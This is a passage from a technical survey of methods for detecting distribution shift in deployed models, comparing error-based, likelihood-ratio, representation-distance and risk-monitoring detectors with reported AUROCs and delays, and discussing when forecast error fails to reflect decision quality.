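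Guo and Su first examined how this error behaves in normal driving. They fitted hidden Markov models, which assume that the data switch between a few unobserved states, to recordings from highways (NGSIM), mixed city traffic (nuScenes) and dense, unstructured city traffic (ApolloScape). Models with two states fitted best in all three datasets. Errors are low in one state, which corresponds to routine traffic, and high in the other, which corresponds to events such as abrupt maneuvers or one vehicle blocking the view of another. The probability of switching between them ranges from 0.15 per step for cars following one another on a highway to 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians. Guo and Su also describe the high-error state as lasting several steps, which fits the highway figures better than the urban ones.

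A detector that expects only one kind of normal error may mistake the high-error mode for a shift. DC-MMD instead compares recent errors with the whole normal distribution, in four steps:

1. It pairs each error with the one before it. A sequence of four low errors followed by four high ones has the same average and variance as one that alternates between low and high, but the pairs differ. This lets the detector notice a change in how often the modes switch.
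2. It collects the errors in blocks of 50, the best of the four lengths that Guo and Su tried. Shorter blocks were noisier and longer ones delayed detection.
3. It measures how far the pairs in each block are from those in the training data, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity within the block, plus the average similarity within the training pairs, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. Similarity is close to 1 for nearly identical pairs and falls toward 0 as they move apart.
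4. It subtracts a constant from the MMD and adds the result to a running sum that resets at zero, as in CUSUM. An alarm follows when the sum exceeds a threshold.

The constant in the last step should make the sum drift downward in normal driving. Guo and Su set it to 0.05, the average MMD of normal blocks. Strictly, that gives no drift in either direction, so a slightly larger constant would be safer.

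They compared DC-MMD with five other detectors that use the same stream of errors. The first two score each error separately.

| Detector | Highway | Mixed city | Dense city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of each error | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian mixture, each error | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Standard CUSUM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CUSUM with a Gaussian mixture | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
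| CUSUM with separate modes | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Moving from the better pointwise detector to a standard CUSUM raises the AUROC by 0.07 or 0.08. Treating the two modes separately adds another 0.06 to 0.08, and comparing pairs, as DC-MMD does, adds 0.05 to 0.07. Accumulating evidence thus accounts for only about a third of the total gain, and most of the rest comes from describing normal errors better.

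DC-MMD needs no assumption about the errors after the shift. In a test with an unknown shift, its average delay was 16.7 steps, compared with 25.8 for a standard CUSUM. A CUSUM designed for a minimum shift took 16.4 steps, but it requires a suitable choice of that minimum. Occasional very large errors lengthened DC-MMD's delay by at most 18%, compared with as much as 52% for the standard CUSUM. These delays are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the paper reports them at a mean time to false alarm of about 1 or 2, without a unit, although its theory guarantees at least one block of 50 steps.

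The shifts in the test changed the inputs only slightly but raised the forecast error a lot. Guo and Su moved the recorded vehicle positions by about half a meter on average and by at most one meter, and kept speed and acceleration within their normal range. The average forecast error still rose from 1.17 to 2.89 meters. If the spread of the errors grew in proportion, the variance ratio would be about 6, far above the 1.5 of the running example's distant domain. The results therefore show that pooling can recover a large change in error hidden by normal variation, but they provide little evidence about domains where the error hardly changes.

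### The direction of the errors

An error's direction can contain information that its size does not. Suppose a fault adds a bias of two standard deviations along one direction of a 64-dimensional error. Q rises on average from 64 to only 68, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 from a single step. If the direction is known, measuring the error along it alone raises the AUROC to 0.92.

Li and colleagues use this idea to improve on their residual energy. They show that a world model's existing bias can distort the energy's response to a shift. In one dimension, if the model has a bias b and the shift adds s, the squared error changes by

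(b + s)² − b² = 2bs + s²

With b = 0.5 and s = −0.5, the shift cancels the bias and the squared error falls by 0.25. Even without a bias, the squared error changes in proportion to s², which is tiny for small shifts. The error itself changes in proportion to s, so a score based on its direction is much more sensitive to small shifts. But the monitor must be given the directions to examine. Li and colleagues take them from a linear model of how possible disturbances would alter the predictions, and their method does not improve detection of shifts outside those directions.

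### Likelihood ratios against a background model

A model's surprisal depends partly on how predictable the text is in general. A second model, trained on broader or deliberately corrupted data, can estimate this. The detector uses the difference between the two models' surprisals, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a company's standard legal notice has an average surprise of 2.0 per token under the monitored model and 1.2 under a background model, while ordinary training text has 3.0 and 3.1. By the monitored model's surprise alone, the notice looks more normal than the training text. Subtracting the background model's surprise gives +0.8 for the notice and −0.1 for the training text, which correctly ranks the notice as more unusual. The method works only if the background model predicts the shifted text relatively well, so choosing a background model means guessing what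 shifts will look like.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why some such guess is unavoidable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD depends on p(x | OOD) divided by p(x), and a model of the training data provides only p(x). Suppose the training data and the OOD data are both Gaussian with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. Ranking by the exact training density gives −2 and +2 the same score and yields an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking by x itself, which is equivalent to ranking by the likelihood ratio here, yields 0.92. A worse model of the training data, with its mean far below zero, would produce that better ranking.

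### Distances between representations

A detector can also compare a model's internal representation of an input with those of the training data. In the summarization test of *AP-OOD*, perplexity tended to rate CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than in-distribution inputs. The Mahalanobis distance between an input's average representation and those of the training data reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the same articles.

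Averaging a text's token representations can discard the information that distinguishes OOD texts from normal ones. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

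The paper's own method replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns several query vectors from the training data, and each gives more weight to the tokens that match it best. The detector compares each query's weighted average with the same average over the training texts, then adds up the squared differences for all the queries. If every token gets equal weight and there are as many queries as dimensions, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

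| Signal, for a model trained on BBC news | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbors, input representation | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input representation | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Attention pooling, input representation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

This is the clearest case of a close domain that perplexity misses and another signal detects. None of these detectors was trained on OOD examples, so they could not have learned to recognize these particular data sets. But a detector this sensitive to individual tokens may respond to a publisher's formatting as well as its content. The improvement was much smaller for translation. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal texts, attention pooling accepted 70% of OOD texts on average, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

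Representations can also outperform prediction errors when both come from the same model. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA model on normal data from a small nuclear reactor, then added artificial disturbances to its temperature readings, heat removal and power. The distance to the nearest normal representations balanced missed disturbances against false alarms better than the model's prediction error did. The paper describes the test as a sanity check of its own system. Some of the disturbances changed the readings directly, and such faults were also easy to detect without forecasts in the simulated lander.

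### Adding a signal to an existing detector

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, add a new signal, PLUS, to existing detectors for image classifiers. They argue that images far from the training data don't activate the features typical of the predicted class, whereas images close to it activate them almost normally. PLUS therefore checks for unusual combinations of those features.

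A sparse autoencoder converts the classifier's internal representation into a small number of active features from a list of 6,144. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 features that are most active on that class's training images. It calculates a Mahalanobis distance in the space these features span, using the mean and covariance of the predicted class. It then puts this distance and the existing score on a common scale and adds them, giving the distance half the weight of the score.

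Shin and Kim tested 18 detectors on seven networks trained on ImageNet. PLUS raised the average AUROC on near-OOD images in all 126 combinations of detector and network. The average gain per network was between 0.03 and 0.08, and the weakest detectors generally gained most. A random set of 16 directions gave no improvement, so the choice of features matters. The AUROC sometimes fell on individual far-OOD data sets, but by less than 0.02.

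Even with PLUS, data close to the training set remain harder to detect than distant data. On the three main networks, the best near-OOD AUROC after adding PLUS was about 0.82, while the best far-OOD values were between 0.93 and 0.96. PLUS also needs a predicted class, so it can't be attached directly to a model that forecasts sensor readings.

### Training on example outliers

If some OOD data are available, outlier exposure can use them as example outliers and train a classifier to be uncertain about them. Li, Lu and colleagues compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outliers and one without. Training with outliers improved detection on most data sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on familiar data, and by more than 10% on familiar classes with altered appearance.

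Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to OOD data shared this weakness. Example outliers are most useful when an operator already knows which shifts to expect.

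### What the detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual detectors for classifiers measure the wrong thing. Distances between representations measure whether an input produces unusual features, and uncertainty measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that separates cats from dogs might confidently label an airplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what distinguishes airplanes from animals.

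A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. Uncertainty can cause the opposite error, making familiar inputs look new. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects have more than one correct label, so the classifier is uncertain about them, and the AUROC for separating them from photographs of new classes was only about 0.6.

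More training data doesn't solve the problem for methods that measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar data still exist. The features a model learns become more useful as models get larger, but only slowly. Even for the largest network tested, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and new classes had an error (one minus the AUROC) above 0.05 on a difficult set of new classes.

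By this argument, these detectors have no general guarantee, but they can still be useful, since many have AUROCs above 0.9 on distant data. The argument also applies in part to prediction errors, which measure whether an outcome was hard to predict. An error monitor has the advantage of using the actual outcome, so a confident but wrong forecast is evidence that the input is out of distribution. But it misses a new domain that is as predictable as the training data, just as the classifier treated dogs as cats.

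### When a missed shift is harmless

In the running example's close domain, the typical error is only 2.5% larger than usual. If people use the forecasts directly, for example to check tomorrow's temperature, missing this shift does them very little harm. An alarm might be a nuisance, because someone would have to investigate a model that still works.

Lee (2026) found in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift and measuring its harm are different tasks. Lee trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels intended to include the correct one 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of sets that include the correct label.

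Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, although the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 percentage points for predicting the sales office to 77.1 for predicting payment terms. An operator who relied on the alarms alone could not have told which tasks had failed. The detectors were very sensitive, since the tests had at least 88,000 items and one detector's limit was 0.002 instead of the conventional 0.1. The rank correlation between the size of the detected shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

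A classifier's reliance on a single input feature was more informative. Classifiers that relied more on one feature tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. An operator can calculate this reliance before deployment. Several of the classifiers that failed worst relied on a document number, whose values were almost all new after the shift. The measure worked well for the gradient-boosted decision trees in the main test but poorly for neural networks. Lee also found that the classifiers that failed worst became more confident as they failed, so monitoring their uncertainty would have been misleading.

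### Monitoring harm directly

Another option is to monitor the model's average loss, or risk, instead of the distribution. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit for the normal risk and a lower limit for the average risk since deployment. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the increase an operator is willing to tolerate.

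Measuring the loss requires correct labels, which are often expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a second model label most of the data and use a few correct labels to remove its bias:

estimated risk = loss with the second model's labels on unlabeled data + (true loss − loss with the second model's labels) on labeled data

If the first term is 0.20 and the losses on the labeled data are 0.25 and 0.18, the estimate is 0.20 + (0.25 − 0.18) = 0.27. The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the second model is, but a better second model makes it less noisy. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, without assumptions about the kind of shift.

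The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled items per step. In one experiment, increasing noise pushed an image classifier's true risk above the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when it used only the labeled items. A method that used no correct labels raised no alarm. In another experiment, a language model began to receive questions that it could not answer. Its true risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500 with the second model's labels and 530 without them.

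Part of the delay between the start of harm and the alarm comes from averaging the risk over the entire time since deployment. If the risk rises by 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05, the average passes the limit only after the bad period is a third as long as the good period before it. After 9,000 good steps, the average takes 3,000 bad steps to reach the limit, even with perfect labels.

For a forecasting model, the next observation serves as the label. If the loss is the squared error, Zhang and colleagues' method monitors average prediction error. A close domain that barely changes this error is then harmless by definition.

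### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

That definition fails when the forecasts are only a means to a decision. The average error variance could rise by 5% because one dimension's variance rose from 1 to 4.2 while the other 63 stayed the same. This small average increase would be a serious problem if the decision depended on that dimension.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small simulated world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the state's 12 numbers affect the task, and the other six describe distractions. They added noise to a perfect model's forecasts, either mainly to the relevant numbers or only to the distractions. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent reached its goal in 97% of attempts with one and 37% with the other.

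Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers, weighted by their importance. Errors in the relevant numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong square. Beyond that point success fell quickly, so a slightly larger error can do much more damage.

In principle, an error monitor could use the same weights. But the weights depend on the task. For example, a color that was a distraction in one version of the world determined the correct goal in another. Wang and colleagues could calculate exact weights because their world is small enough to solve completely, but they report that estimating them from a learned model did not work well.

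Even the size of the relevant errors may not determine whether a model chooses the right action. Suppose two actions would leave a robot 1.0 and 1.2 meters from its goal. A model that predicts 2.0 and 2.2 meters is off by 1.0 meter on both but still chooses the right action, while a model that predicts 1.15 and 1.05 meters is off by only 0.15 on both and chooses the wrong one.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the larger part of a learned world model's prediction error can matter less for ranking actions than the smaller part. They restarted simulated tasks from the same state, compared 300 possible action sequences, and split the squared prediction error into a part shared by all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting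 only the smaller part improved the ranking more. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

These experiments show a limitation of error monitors, although they did not include a domain shift. In operation, a robot sees only the outcome of the action it takes, so its prediction errors can't show directly whether it ranked the possible actions correctly. In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the part of a model's training that keeps its representations of different states apart. The representations became nearly identical and therefore easy to predict, so the prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the success rate fell on every task.

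Signals from inside the model may give some warning of such failures. In the block-pushing task with distant goals, Walker and colleagues used a sparse summary of the world model's internal activity to predict which attempts would fail, with an AUROC of 0.96.

Risk monitoring can also detect bad decisions if its loss measures them, for example by counting failed attempts. Counting failures makes the monitor slower, because a 100-step attempt provides 100 sets of prediction errors but only one success or failure.
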